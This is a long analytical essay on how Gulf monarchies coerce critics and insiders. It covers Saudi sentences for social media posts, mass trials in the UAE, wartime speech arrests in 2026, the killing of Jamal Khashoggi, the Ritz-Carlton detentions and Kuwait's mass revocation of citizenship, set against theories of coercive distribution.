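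But punishment deters only people who hear of it, and the Saudi state did little to publicise these cases. It held hearings in secret and kept al-Sadhan's family uninformed for nearly two years. Much of the news came from relatives and exiled activists. In a Fox News interview in September 2023, Crown Prince Mohammed confirmed al-Ghamdi's death sentence, said he was ashamed of it and blamed bad laws that judges had to follow. He may have wanted to frighten Saudis and reassure foreign investors, but if he had wanted only to deter critics, he would have had little reason to say he was ashamed.

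Al-Ghamdi's brother Saeed, a well-known government critic living in London, said the sentence was meant to punish him after he refused to return. A third brother, Asaad, was sentenced to 20 years in 2024, also for posts. The family connection may explain why the state noticed a man with so few readers. It does not explain al-Shehab's 34-year sentence, since she had no famous relative in exile.

Fear among judges fits al-Shehab's case better. In April 2022, a month after her first sentence, the authorities arrested several judges of the Specialised Criminal Court. Prosecutors later charged some of them with treason, reportedly for being too lenient. The judges who raised al-Shehab's sentence in August therefore had a strong personal reason to be harsh. On this view, senior officials did not need to choose the 34-year sentence themselves, because they had already made it dangerous for judges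 to be lenient. Al-Sadhan was sentenced a year before these arrests, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

Two selection effects also make the pattern look stranger than it is. The police had arrested many of the best-known critics inside the kingdom by 2018, and others, such as Ghanem Al-Masarir, live abroad, so most of the critics left to arrest were obscure. The cases known abroad are probably the most extreme, since a teacher sentenced to six months for a post is unlikely to make international news.

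Deterrence probably helps explain why the authorities prosecute obscure people, but it explains the length of particular sentences less well. Pressure from abroad may have contributed to the later cuts. Al-Doush is British and al-Shehab studied in Britain, so both cases attracted attention there. But al-Sadhan's sister is an American citizen who has campaigned for him for years, and his sentence has not changed.

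### Mass trials in the UAE and cases in smaller states

The UAE has often tried its critics in groups. In March 2011, 133 Emiratis signed a petition asking for an elected parliament with real powers. In 2013, the UAE held a mass trial in which many of the defendants belonged to al-Islah, an Islamist group linked to the Muslim Brotherhood. The judges convicted 69 people and sentenced them to between seven and 15 years in prison, with no right of appeal.

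Many of the men convicted in the 2013 Emirati trial stayed in prison after their sentences ended. Emirati law allows the authorities to keep holding prisoners they consider a terrorist threat, supposedly for counselling, with no fixed limit. In December 2023, while Dubai was hosting the UN climate conference, the state put 84 defendants on trial, including many of these men and the activist Ahmed Mansoor. Prosecutors said the defendants had set up a terrorist organisation, the Justice and Dignity Committee, which supporters say defended political prisoners. Much of the alleged conduct dated from 2010 and 2011 and had already featured in the 2013 trial.

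In July 2024 the court sentenced 43 of the defendants to life in prison. It had dismissed the charges against another 24 because courts had already tried them for the same acts, but in June 2025 the country's highest court reversed the dismissal and sentenced them to life as well. As in 2013, neither unrest nor a shortage of money for benefits can explain why the government wanted these men in prison. The government may still have feared an Islamist revival, or seen no advantage in letting them go.

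People prosecuted individually in the smaller states have usually been freed sooner. The Qatari poet Mohammed al-Ajami recited verses that praised the Tunisian revolution and mocked Arab rulers, and recordings of his poems spread online. In 2012 a court sentenced him to life in prison for inciting the overthrow of the government and insulting the emir. An appeal court cut the sentence to 15 years, and the emir pardoned him in 2016. In Oman, a court sentenced the activist Said Jaddad to a year in prison in 2015 for a blog post that compared protests in Dhofar province with an armed rebellion there decades earlier. He was free by the end of August 2016.

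### The wartime arrests of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with missile and drone strikes on the Gulf states. All six governments quickly warned people not to share unverified information about the war. By May, Amnesty International had counted more than 1,000 arrests for what people had posted, filmed or said.

| | Arrests the government announced | Other evidence |
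|---|---|---|
| UAE | At least 375 by 8 April | Reports of dozens of British detainees |
| Qatar | 313 by 9 March | |
| Bahrain | 47 by 14 March | More than 303 arrests by 5 May, according to human rights groups, including some after protests |
| Kuwait | 33 by 30 March | Rulings on 204 defendants by 7 May |
| Saudi Arabia | None | At least three foreigners detained |
| Oman | None | |

Some of these people had posted false reports or AI-generated footage, but the authorities also arrested people for posting genuine videos of missiles, expressing solidarity with Iranians and mourning Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Abu Dhabi police announced 109 arrests on a single day. The deterrent purpose is much clearer here than in the Saudi trials, because the governments of the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait published the numbers themselves during the war, while other residents were deciding whether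 to share what they had seen.

Saudi Arabia and Oman may have arrested fewer people, or they may not have publicized the arrests. A journalist in Riyadh told Amnesty International that nobody there spoke openly about the strikes. The Saudi government also asked Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to restrict 144 accounts and pages, and the company complied. The UAE asked it to restrict 18 accounts. Meta found that they had not broken its own rules but restricted them anyway.

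Kuwait set up a state security court in April, and its rulings show how a government can intimidate many people while imprisoning few. Of the 204 defendants, the court jailed 25, most of them for three years. It acquitted some and suspended the punishment of most of the others, which remains a threat to those who stay in the country. Plainclothes officers arrested the journalist Ahmed Shihab-Eldin on 3 March for reposting war images that international media had already published, and he spent 52 days in detention. The court acquitted him of one charge and suspended punishment on two. SMEX records that the state then took away his citizenship.

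Bahrain's sentences were harsher. By 12 May a criminal court had sentenced 34 people, with prison terms of up to ten years. On 15 June it gave another 12 people ten years each, in cases that involved spreading sensitive data and photographing restricted sites, and fined some of them 2,000 dinars ($5,300). Arab News described the charge as support for the enemy in its headline, *Bahrain sentences 12 people to 10 years' imprisonment for supporting Iranian attacks* (2026). Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether these people helped Iran choose targets or only filmed smoke from a balcony.

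Emirati authorities have also detained people for reasons that seem unrelated to anything they posted. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026) reports that they have arbitrarily detained at least five Shia foreign residents since the war began.

### Phone checks on migrant workers

Foreign workers had never received most of the state's welfare benefits, but the new restrictions applied to them too. Researchers for *Gulf States* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, interviewed 38 Indian, Nepali and Bangladeshi workers in March and spoke with 15 workers and community leaders in April. Several people in Kuwait, Bahrain, the UAE and Qatar described police checking phones at random. Police in Kuwait looked through a restaurant worker's phone while he was on his way to work. He said that people had faced fines of up to 1,000 dinars (about $3,200) for having images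 of an attack. He doesn't post anything because a fine that large would be nearly seven months of his pay.

These checks don't require spyware. An officer who scrolls through a stranger's phone at a bus stop finds much less than Pegasus would collect, but the only expense is his wages, and everyone who sees the search knows that they could be searched too.

Workers also became afraid to speak about matters unrelated to the war. Three workers in Bahrain whose employers had not paid them refused to talk to a journalist, even anonymously. A Bangladeshi worker said that people were afraid to complain if a company gave them no work. Independent unions for migrants barely exist in the Gulf, so workers often have few ways besides publicity to press employers for unpaid wages.

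### The security argument

Gulf governments faced a real emergency. Iran's attacks killed at least 28 people and injured hundreds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Amnesty International announces Iran attacks on Gulf states may be war crimes*. An attacker can use videos of strikes to see what he hit and videos of interceptions to help locate air defences. False reports can also cause panic. Several of the workers who spoke to Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International thought some of the restrictions were useful for this reason.

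International law allows governments to limit speech in wartime, but only through clear rules that are necessary and proportionate. Amnesty International argues that blanket bans on sharing information do not meet this standard. Ukraine, which has faced far heavier bombardment, has shown that narrower rules are possible. It has punished people for revealing troop positions, but has protected its air defences by delaying footage of strikes rather than banning it. Journalists have been able to publish footage of strikes on civilian sites after three hours and on military sites after twelve.

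The security argument also covers only some of the arrests. It is strongest for live footage of air defences and much weaker for reposting pictures that news agencies had already published. Mourning Khamenei gave Iran no military information, though Bahrain's Sunni rulers may have worried that public grief among their Shia subjects would turn into protest. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Exploiting the Wartime Context* (2026) adds that governments repeatedly cited security without publishing enough information to identify what the accused had done.

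Some migrants suspected that Gulf governments were protecting business. One worker in the UAE thought the government did not want people to post anything because visitors "might stop coming". This is plausible, since the UAE depends on tourists and foreign investors. Saudi prosecutors had already announced legal action against anyone "harming the reputation of tourism" in April 2025, before the war, partly under the Anti-Cybercrime Law. A wish to protect business would help explain why governments punished people for accurate videos as well as false ones.

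Secrecy also had drawbacks for the governments. Residents found it harder to learn what was happening around them, and police made people delete videos that might have served as evidence if a court ever tried Iranian commanders for attacks on civilians.

### A death sentence for blasphemy

A Saudi case from the summer of 2026 resembles al-Ghamdi's, but it concerned religion and the defendant was a foreigner. Anojan Sivarasa, a Tamil migrant worker from Sri Lanka, wrote a Facebook comment that the authorities considered insulting to the Prophet Muhammad. *Saudi blasphemy laws* (Dissanayake, 2026) traces the case to a quarrel among Sri Lankans. A stray dog had become famous online for following Hindu pilgrims for hundreds of kilometres, and a video then showed a young Muslim man kicking it.

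According to Amnesty International USA's *Saudi Arabia* (2026), police arrested Sivarasa on 1 July even though he had deleted the comment and posted a video apology. A criminal court in al-Ahsa, in eastern Saudi Arabia, gave him five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals, the maximum penalties under Article 6 of the Anti-Cybercrime Law. On 17 September an appeal court sentenced him to death for blasphemy. Saudi Arabia has no complete written criminal code, so judges can impose penalties, including death, based on their own reading of Islamic law.

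Political deterrence explains Sivarasa's prison sentence less well than al-Ghamdi's. Sivarasa had not criticised the rulers, and the Saudi state claimed religious authority long before the internet existed. Many Saudis who would like more freedom to discuss unemployment might still want the state to punish insults to the Prophet.

Sivarasa also had his government's help. Daily FT's *Saudi Supreme Court sets aside death sentence on Sri Lankan Anojan Sivarasa* (2026) describes how a delegation sent by Sri Lanka, which included a member of parliament and a senior state lawyer, worked with Saudi lawyers on the appeal. The Supreme Court overturned the death sentence on 13 October, less than four weeks after the appeal court had imposed it. Al-Ghamdi, a Saudi citizen, had waited more than a year for his to be overturned. Pandey's *Saudi Arabia Overturns Sri Lankan Worker's Death Sentence* (2026)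 reported that it was still unclear whether Sivarasa would go free or face further proceedings.

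## The killing of Jamal Khashoggi and the coercion of insiders

Most of the people Gulf courts have jailed for online posts had no connection to their rulers. But Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist killed by state agents in Istanbul in 2018, had worked among princes for much of his career. The men Saudi authorities locked in a Riyadh hotel in 2017 included some of the richest in the country. If generosity makes force unnecessary for anyone, it should do so for people who have received this much.

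### A journalist close to the court

Khashoggi reported on al-Qaeda early in his career and later edited newspapers. In 2003 he lost his job as editor of a Saudi daily that had offended conservative clerics. Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former intelligence chief who was then an ambassador, took him on as an adviser, and Khashoggi later returned to the editor's job. He also ran a television channel in Bahrain, but the government there shut it down on its first day on air.

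The fullest account of Khashoggi's life and death is the UN Human Rights Council's *Annex to the Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2019), by Agnès Callamard, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. She found that Saudi dissidents did not regard him as one of them, and that some wondered whether he was an informant. He never publicly opposed the ruling family or called for replacing Crown Prince Mohammed.

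In 2016 the Saudi authorities banned Khashoggi from writing, appearing on television and attending conferences, reportedly because he had seemed to criticise Donald Trump, then US president-elect. He left for the United States in September 2017 and began writing for the *Washington Post*. By going into exile, he lost his property and most of his income. His wife had to divorce him, and some of his children could not leave Saudi Arabia.

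Witnesses told Callamard that Saudi emissaries, including the crown prince's media adviser, Saud al-Qahtani, had also promised Khashoggi work and a position if he came home. He stayed away because he feared what would happen to him.

By then Saudi Arabia could probably read some of Khashoggi's messages. He was often in touch with Omar Abdulaziz, the satirist in Canada whose phone the Saudi operator of Pegasus had infected. In one message he compared the crown prince to Pac-Man, always hungry for more victims, and predicted that "oppression will reach even those who are cheering him". Citizen Lab published its findings about Abdulaziz's phone on 1 October 2018, the day before Khashoggi died. Amnesty International later found that someone had put Pegasus on the phone of his fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, four days after the killing.

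Abdulaziz has sued NSO, alleging that its spyware let the Saudi authorities spy on Khashoggi, which the company denies. Nobody has shown that the intercepted messages led to the decision to kill him. His killers did not need spyware to find him, because he went to the Saudi consulate where they were waiting.

### The consulate in Istanbul

On 28 September 2018 Khashoggi walked into the Saudi consulate in Istanbul unannounced. He needed a certificate showing that he was free to marry Cengiz. The staff were friendly and told him to come back on 2 October. On the afternoon of this first visit, a security attaché at the consulate discussed it by phone with Maher Mutreb, an intelligence officer who worked for al-Qahtani, and described Khashoggi as one of the people Saudi Arabia was looking for.

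Fifteen Saudi officials had reached Istanbul by the morning of 2 October, nine of them on a private jet with diplomatic clearance. The consul general told non-Saudi employees to stay home or leave at noon, and others to remain in their offices. At 13:02 Mutreb and Salah Tubaigy, a forensic doctor from the Interior Ministry, talked about cutting up a body and wrapping the pieces, and Mutreb asked whether the "sacrificial animal" had arrived.

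Khashoggi came in at 13:15, while Cengiz waited outside with his phones. The men told him Interpol wanted him and they were taking him back to Saudi Arabia. They ordered him to text his son. He refused, and asked whether they were going to drug him. Intelligence officers who studied the recording think the men may have injected him with a sedative and then suffocated him with a plastic bag. Turkish analysts heard what they took to be a saw at 13:39, though Callamard could not identify the sound.

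At about three o'clock a consular van drove to the consul general's residence, where cameras filmed men carrying in plastic bags and a suitcase. Another member of the team left the consulate by the back door, wearing a false beard and what looked like Khashoggi's clothes. Khashoggi's remains have never been found.

Over the next four months, Saudi officials and defendants gave a series of incompatible accounts.

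| Date | Saudi account |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2018 | Khashoggi left the consulate shortly after his visit |
| 5 October | The crown prince says the same and is "very keen" to know what happened |
| 20 October | He died in a fight with men who were trying to persuade him to go home |
| 21 October | It was a "rogue operation" by officials who exceeded their authority |
| 25 October | The killing was premeditated |
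| 15 November | The chief negotiator had decided to kill him if talks failed, and he died of a drug overdose |
| 31 January 2019 | Three defendants say they covered his mouth to keep him quiet and killed him by accident |

In the Saudi prosecutor's November version, the deputy head of intelligence, Ahmed Asiri, had ordered the team to bring Khashoggi back by persuasion, or by force if persuasion failed. Even by this account, the state had planned to kidnap him if he refused to return.

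### What the inquiries established

Callamard considered four explanations, ranging from a planned murder to an accident during a kidnapping, and judged two the most credible. Either the team came to kill Khashoggi, or it came to kidnap him and would kill him if that failed. A team that only wanted to take him home would have had little use for a forensic doctor or a man disguised as Khashoggi. On the recording she heard no surprise at his death and no attempt to revive him.

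Her evidence had serious limits. Turkish intelligence said it had at least seven hours of recordings but played her only 45 minutes, and would not let her copy or authenticate them. Turkey, a regional rival of Saudi Arabia, chose what she heard. However, the Saudi prosecutor also concluded that officials had drugged Khashoggi, killed him and cut up his body, so those facts do not depend on the Turkish recordings alone.

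Physical evidence was scarce because 17 Saudi officials, including a toxicologist, had worked in the consulate and residence before Turkish investigators could search either building. Callamard concluded that the Saudi officials had cleaned the crime scene. She held the Saudi state responsible for the killing and found enough credible evidence to justify investigating the crown prince, but she reached no conclusion about his guilt. Every expert she consulted thought it inconceivable that he did not know about a criminal mission against Khashoggi.

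The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, stated in *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi* (2021) that the crown prince had approved an operation "to capture or kill" Khashoggi. The first Trump administration had withheld the document, which was unlawful according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How America Can Deliver Justice for Jamal Khashoggi*. The Biden administration released it in February 2021.

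The public version of the assessment infers the crown prince's approval from his control of decisions in the kingdom, his support for using violence to silence dissidents abroad, and the people involved. Seven of the fifteen men belonged to his personal protective force, which answers only to him. Their involvement is the strongest evidence, because bodyguards are unlikely to leave the country on a secret mission without telling the man they guard. The public version cites no intercepted order, and it does not establish when Saudi officials decided to harm Khashoggi, or whether the crown prince approved a murder or a kidnapping that might end in one.

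ODNI also says that the crown prince's aides probably feared he would fire or arrest them if they failed to complete a task, and so were unlikely to act without his consent. But the same fear could have led the team to kill Khashoggi on its own initiative rather than return without him. The doctor and the disguise make this less likely, because someone arranged both before the team left Riyadh.

The crown prince denies ordering the killing. He told CBS in a 2019 interview that he had "absolutely not" ordered it, but accepted responsibility as the country's leader. The Saudi government rejected the American assessment as false.

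Saudi prosecutors charged eleven people and tried them behind closed doors. Diplomats from Turkey and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could attend if they kept what they heard to themselves. Some of the defendants' lawyers argued that state employees could not object to their superiors' orders. Asiri admitted telling the team to persuade Khashoggi to return but denied authorising force. In December 2019 the court sentenced five men to death and three to prison, and acquitted the other three, including Asiri. Prosecutors never charged al-Qahtani, though they said he had met the team before it left and had called Khashoggi's presence abroad a threat to national security.

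In May 2020 Khashoggi's son Salah announced that the family had forgiven the killers, as Quick News Africa's *We have forgiven My Father's Killers* reported. Under Saudi law this allowed the court to spare the five men's lives, and that September it sentenced them to 20 years each. The forgiveness may have been sincere, but the family was in no position to refuse. The state had earlier barred some of Khashoggi's children from travelling, and Callamard learned that it had since offered them a large financial package. Salah denied any settlement and wrote of the rulers' "acts of generosity and humanity".

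### The crown prince's return to favour

In November 2018, the United States, Canada, Germany and France each imposed sanctions or travel bans on 17 or 18 Saudis. Germany also suspended arms sales. None of these governments announced measures against the crown prince.

The court cases ended without a judgment on Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's role. Turkey put 26 Saudis on trial in their absence, but in April 2022 a court in Istanbul transferred the case to Saudi Arabia, where the courts had already closed their own. Turkey was short of foreign money at the time and wanted better relations with the kingdom. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan visited Saudi Arabia later that month.

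In the United States, Cengiz and a human rights group Khashoggi had founded sued the crown prince for damages. In September 2022 King Salman made the crown prince, his son, prime minister, a post that Saudi kings normally hold. The Biden administration then told the court that the crown prince was immune as a head of government, and a judge dismissed the claim against him in December.

On 18 November 2025 the crown prince visited the White House, where he called the killing a "huge mistake". Trump told reporters that the crown prince had known nothing about it, which contradicted American intelligence findings, as Brand noted in *Trump contradicts CIA intelligence on Khashoggi's death while defending Saudi crown prince*. In August 2026 the crown prince was in Paris for agreements on defence, investment and artificial intelligence, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, France sign agreements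 spanning defense, AI and investment* (2026).

Oil wealth probably also helped Mohammed bin Salman withstand the reaction to Khashoggi's killing. Foreign governments wanted Saudi investment, arms contracts and stable oil supplies, and a poorer ruler would have had less to offer them. He still faced several years of awkward diplomacy, and the killing may have made him more cautious, since no comparable Saudi killing abroad has come to light.

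### The Ritz-Carlton detentions

On 4 November 2017 the Saudi authorities began detaining princes, ministers and businessmen in what they called a campaign against corruption. They held many of them at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The detainees included Alwaleed bin Talal, the kingdom's best-known investor, who had financed Khashoggi's television channel; Bakr bin Laden, who ran a construction company that had grown rich on royal contracts; and Waleed al-Ibrahim, who controlled a large broadcaster. The authorities also detained Prince Miteb, a son of the late King Abdullah. Miteb had commanded the National Guard, a military force separate from the regular army, until King Salman dismissed him on the day the arrests began.

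Most detainees went free without a public trial after agreeing to hand over money, property or shares. In January 2019 the royal court announced that the authorities had summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses, and had settled with 87 of them. It said they had recovered more than 400 billion riyals ($107 billion). That is more than the Citizen Account has paid out since its launch, although much of the total was in property and companies, which outsiders cannot value.

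According to the *New York Times*, 17 detainees needed hospital treatment for physical abuse, and one later died in custody. The government denied mistreating anyone. Callamard found reasonable grounds to believe that al-Qahtani was one of two officials who interrogated and threatened Lebanon's prime minister, Saad Hariri, in a residence on the hotel's grounds to make him resign. Hariri's family had made its fortune from Saudi building contracts.

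The government's explanation is partly believable. Well-connected Saudis had profited from state contracts for decades, and many ordinary citizens were pleased to see them arrested. But when nearly everyone at the top has broken the rules, a ruler can choose whom to punish. Emmons, Grim and Swisher (2018), in *Saudi Crown Prince Boasted That Jared Kushner Was “In His Pocket”*, reported that the crown prince told confidants that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, had discussed with him the names of royals who opposed his rise. A spokesman for Kushner's lawyer said the story was false. If it is true, loyalty may have mattered as much as corruption in deciding whom to arrest.

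The finance minister said the settlements from the detentions would pay for the monthly allowance the king granted state employees in January 2018. The government was using some of the money it took from a few people who had received a great deal to fund welfare for many who had received less.

### Whether generosity to insiders makes coercion unnecessary

Khashoggi's case is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that benefits and coercion are substitutes. By 2018 he was no longer receiving anything from the state. It had taken away his column and his access, then offered him a new position, and used force after he declined. This is what one would expect if the state reserved violence for people it could not buy with money.

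The hotel detainees are a better test, because many of them were rich, well connected and publicly loyal until the day of their arrest. Their wealth did not protect them and may have been the reason they were detained. Command of the National Guard, a television network or billions of dollars invested abroad might give someone the means to threaten the ruler, which a free hospital visit does not. A ruler who buys loyalty with such assets therefore also creates people he has reason to fear. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor add that co-opting rivals makes them easier for rulers to identify and target.

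However, only a small part of the Saudi elite was detained at the Ritz-Carlton. The royal family has thousands of members, and most kept their allowances and their freedom. Generosity may have been enough to keep many of them loyal, but no one can observe how they would have behaved without it. After November 2017 they also knew what could happen to a disloyal prince, so their obedience since then is poor evidence that benefits work on their own.

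*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* has the same difficulty. In its online appendix, Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) report that rising oil income makes an autocratic regime less likely to lose power to a rival autocratic group, but does not make democratisation less likely. Oil therefore seems to help rulers against people who might replace them with another dictatorship. It could do so by making those people content or by paying for the forces that deter them.

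### One ruler or the system

Perhaps these events reflect Mohammed bin Salman rather than the Gulf monarchies. Khashoggi's career supports this. When he angered powerful people in 2003, he lost his job, but a prince gave him another. Senior princes still shared power then, so someone who fell out with one could turn to another. By 2018 nobody in the kingdom could protect him from the crown prince. The arrests also continued after rivals had lost their posts. In March 2020 the authorities detained Mohammed bin Nayef, the previous crown prince, and the king's brother Ahmed.

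Yet Gulf rulers had used force against insiders before Mohammed bin Salman, though he coerced them on a far larger scale. In 2003 Saudi agents in Geneva allegedly drugged Prince Sultan bin Turki, who had criticised the government, and flew him home. In 2020 an English judge found that the ruler of Dubai had arranged the abduction of two of his daughters, one of them in 2000.

Oil wealth may also make rulers like him more likely. Autocracies dominated by one person depend more on oil and other natural resources than other autocracies do. One possible explanation is that oil money lets a leader pay supporters directly instead of building a party or other institutions that could restrain him. Another is that a leader who already dominates prefers to pump more oil, because a more varied economy would enrich potential rivals. Fails (2019) found in *Oil income and the personalization of autocratic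 politics* that rule became more personal after oil income rose, which supports the first explanation.

If Fails is right, the "one ruler" and "the system" explanations are compatible, because oil helps produce rulers with few restraints. Guliyev (2014), in *Unpacking the Political Resource Curse*, found signs of the same process in case studies of Azerbaijan, Cameroon and Venezuela, but argued that oil's effect depends on how a country is already governed.

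The finding fits Saudi Arabia only loosely. Mohammed gathered power between 2015 and 2017, when oil income was far below its peak, so rising income cannot explain the timing. The long boom before 2014 may have left the state with money and security services that one man could take over, but the immediate cause was his father's decision to promote him. Oil wealth is also not enough by itself. Qatar has many times more oil and gas income per citizen than Saudi Arabia, but its emir has not carried out a comparable purge of relatives and businessmen. Fails also measured how personal a regime was, not how often its ruler imprisoned or killed insiders. A dominant ruler may use force against insiders less often, even with fewer people to stop him, because he has fewer rivals left.

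## Benefits and citizenship that can be taken away

Many Gulf citizens depend on the state for a job, a house and a pension, so the state can ruin them by withdrawing these, without sending them to prison. If it also takes away their nationality, they may lose the right to live in the country. Stopping someone's salary attracts much less attention than imprisoning princes or killing a journalist, which can embarrass a government for years.

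### Distribution as coercion

The political scientists Albertus, Fenner and Slater (2018), in *Coercive Distribution*, argue that dictators often hand out benefits as a way of coercing people. They support this with statistics, global and Latin American, and with historical cases from Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers distribute on their own initiative. A dictator may hand out land or jobs when nobody is demanding them, because doing so strengthens his hold on power.
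2. Distribution weakens rival elites. Landlords and merchants lose followers when the state takes over what they used to provide.
3. Ordinary people come to depend on the state, partly because it has pushed aside others who might have supported them.
4. The state can then punish people by taking away what they need. They know this, so it seldom has to.

Albertus and colleagues conclude that distribution under a dictatorship is "less an alternative to coercion than one of its most effective expressions".

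Mexico's land reform, which Albertus has also studied, is an example. For much of the twentieth century the government gave peasants land that they could farm but not sell or mortgage. Private banks would not lend against such land, so farmers had to turn to the government for credit.

In ordinary co-optation, a ruler offers a merchant a contract in exchange for staying out of politics. If the deal ends, the merchant is roughly where he started. Under coercive distribution, people cannot return to where they started because the alternatives to state support are gone. Coercive distribution also does not require their agreement. Someone born in a country where the state employs most citizens never accepted a bargain, but can still suffer for getting involved in politics.

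Some simple algebra shows how this differs from the high wages with which Wintrobe's dictators buy loyalty. Let B be what a person has with the state's support and O what they would have without it. Let p be the chance that the state withdraws its support from a critic, and q the chance that it does so from someone who keeps quiet. The average cost of speaking out is then:

(p − q) × (B − O)

In Wintrobe's model, the dictator increases the benefits people receive from the state. Coercive distribution also removes other sources of support, so people have less to fall back on if they lose those benefits. Surveillance makes critics more likely to lose their benefits, because it helps the state identify them. But if people who keep quiet lose their benefits just as often as critics do, the threat deters nobody.

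Gulf rulers made citizens dependent, as Lowi also argues, but they did not always weaken rival elites. Kuwait's generous land purchases left its leading families with fortunes they could invest abroad. If the ruler had wanted only to make these families dependent, he would have done better to give them something he could take back, such as an annual licence.

### What a Kuwaiti loses with nationality

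Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their nationality since 2024, which makes it the clearest example of what a Gulf citizen can lose. The table combines the citizens' benefits listed in *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (The National, 2025) with the consequences described in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026), a study for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights. The state has made exceptions for some groups.

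| What a citizen has | What happens when nationality goes |
|---|---|
| Identity card | Officials take it and issue a temporary document for stateless people |
| Bank account and phone | Services may stop, because they require a valid card |
| State job | The person may lose it |
| Pension and social support | Payments may stop |
| Health care and schooling | Access may stop |
| House and other property | Subsidies end, and the owner may struggle to exercise property rights |
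| Marriage loan and monthly food rations | The person no longer qualifies |
| Right to live in Kuwait | The person needs another nationality to apply for residence |
| Children's nationality | Children who got theirs through the parent may lose it too |

The state asks those affected to sign a "voluntary" waiver of their nationality and gives them a year to recover an earlier nationality or find a new one. Stockwood considers this practically impossible for people who were born Kuwaiti through a naturalised parent or grandparent. Kuwait already had more than 90,000 Bidoon, long-term residents whom the state does not recognise as citizens, so Kuwaitis were familiar with what life is like without papers.

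Even a temporary loss of benefits or citizenship can do serious harm. The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'* describes a retired civil servant who went without her pension for more than six months and whose bank loan was frozen. Human Rights Watch and another group have also documented deportations in handcuffs, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026).

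### How Kuwait changed the law

Kuwait's 1959 nationality law ranks citizens by whether their ancestors settled in the country before 1920. Article 8 allowed a foreign woman to become a citizen after 15 years of marriage to a Kuwaiti. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024, which let him change the law by decree, and the current campaign to revoke citizenship began a few months later.

The first decree, in December 2024, abolished Article 8. It also let the state revoke nationality for "moral turpitude", dishonesty or acts it considered a threat to its security, as IBTimes UK's *Kuwait Citizenship* explains. The authorities applied the changes to people who had naturalised long before, some of them decades earlier.

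A second decree, in April 2026, allowed officials to use DNA tests in nationality disputes and set prison terms of up to seven years for deliberate fraud. A woman who had naturalised through marriage would lose her nationality if she had no children and her husband died or the marriage ended. Anyone naturalising had three months to give up any other nationality. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that the new rules also cover "Kuwaitis by origin", the group whose status had seemed most secure.

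The April decree also classed nationality decisions as sovereign acts, which courts cannot review. The government had opened an online portal for complaints in May 2025, but a committee appointed by the cabinet handles the appeals. The interior minister chairs the body that decides whose nationality to revoke, and other senior ministers sit on it, so the government controls both the decision and the appeal.

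In August 2026 a third decree barred naturalised citizens and their descendants from voting or standing for office. The ban had little immediate effect because parliament was suspended, but it will exclude them if elections resume.

### How many people, and on what grounds

Almost 50,000 people had lost their Kuwaiti nationality by August 2025. The government stopped publishing regular totals the following month, so later figures are less reliable. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) put the total at more than 50,000 in October 2026, while Stockwood estimated 70,000 in September. With dependants, Stockwood's estimate rises to between 250,000 and 300,000, or 17 to 20 per cent of Kuwait's 1.5 million citizens. It is unclear how many of these dependants lost their own nationality and how many suffered only because a relative lost theirs.

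The October batch reportedly included the billionaire investor Mahmoud Haidar. The lists were shorter by November. On 10 November the official gazette named 35 people who had lost their nationality under Article 11, which concerns dual nationality (Arab Times, *35 Individuals Lose Kuwaiti Citizenship Under Article 11*, 2026). *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (Arab Times, 2026) shows that the campaign was still under way on 6 December.

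The government says it is correcting fraud, such as invented tribal ancestry and false claims of residence. Some of this fraud is real, and many Kuwaitis at first welcomed a campaign against people who had cheated to get generous benefits. But fraud accounts for only a small part of the batches with an available breakdown. IMI Daily's *Kuwait Committee to Revoke Another 5,800 Citizenships* reports that one batch of 5,838 people consisted of 5,706 naturalised wives, 128 people accused of fraud and four with dual nationality. In another batch, described by Al Amir in *Kuwait nears final phase of citizenship review, impacting over 9,400 women*, 9,418 of 9,464 people were women naturalised through marriage. The share of such women was lower across the whole campaign, but by August 2025 they still made up nearly 29,000 of the almost 50,000 people affected, or 58 per cent.

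Saving money is another possible motive, since fewer citizens would mean fewer people to support. Kuwait has run deficits for years, and in 2026 Iran cut off Kuwait's oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz and struck its oil facilities. However, the campaign began well before the war, and the government promised to keep paying the largest group affected.

In December 2024 Kuwait's Civil Service Commission told state bodies to keep paying full salaries to wives who had lost their nationality. In August 2025 the social affairs ministry said that these women would receive all the benefits of citizens if they had "regularised their status", which meant cooperating with the authorities during the revocation process. In September 2026 the state introduced residence permits of up to ten years for some former citizens who had obtained another nationality. Ata's *Kuwait changes residency rules*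 notes that these former citizens pay no annual fee.

The government's aims may have more to do with who counts as a Kuwaiti than with saving money, since the naturalised women can keep their salaries. Melissa Langworthy, who has studied citizenship in the Gulf, thinks the state is telling these women that they are not the mothers it wants for the nation.

Arab Times' *3,701 individuals stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship* (2024) reports that women who lost their citizenship kept their state jobs, but on annual contracts. A woman who had a secure post may earn the same as before, but her employer can now end her employment by not renewing her contract. The state has made her more dependent without spending less on her, which supports Albertus and colleagues' argument even though she had not criticised anyone.

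### Critics and their relatives

A small number of Kuwaitis seem to have lost their nationality because of their politics. Stockwood (2026) describes several cases in *Kuwaiti authorities are stripping activists and dissidents of their nationality*. On 28 July 2026 a decree took nationality from six people, five of them activists living in exile. The preacher Tareq al-Suwaidan and all his dependants lost theirs in 2025 under a decree that mentioned no breach of the law. Salman al-Khalidi lost his while seeking asylum in Britain. Kuwaiti authorities later seized him while he was visiting Iraq, and he is now serving 15 years in prison.

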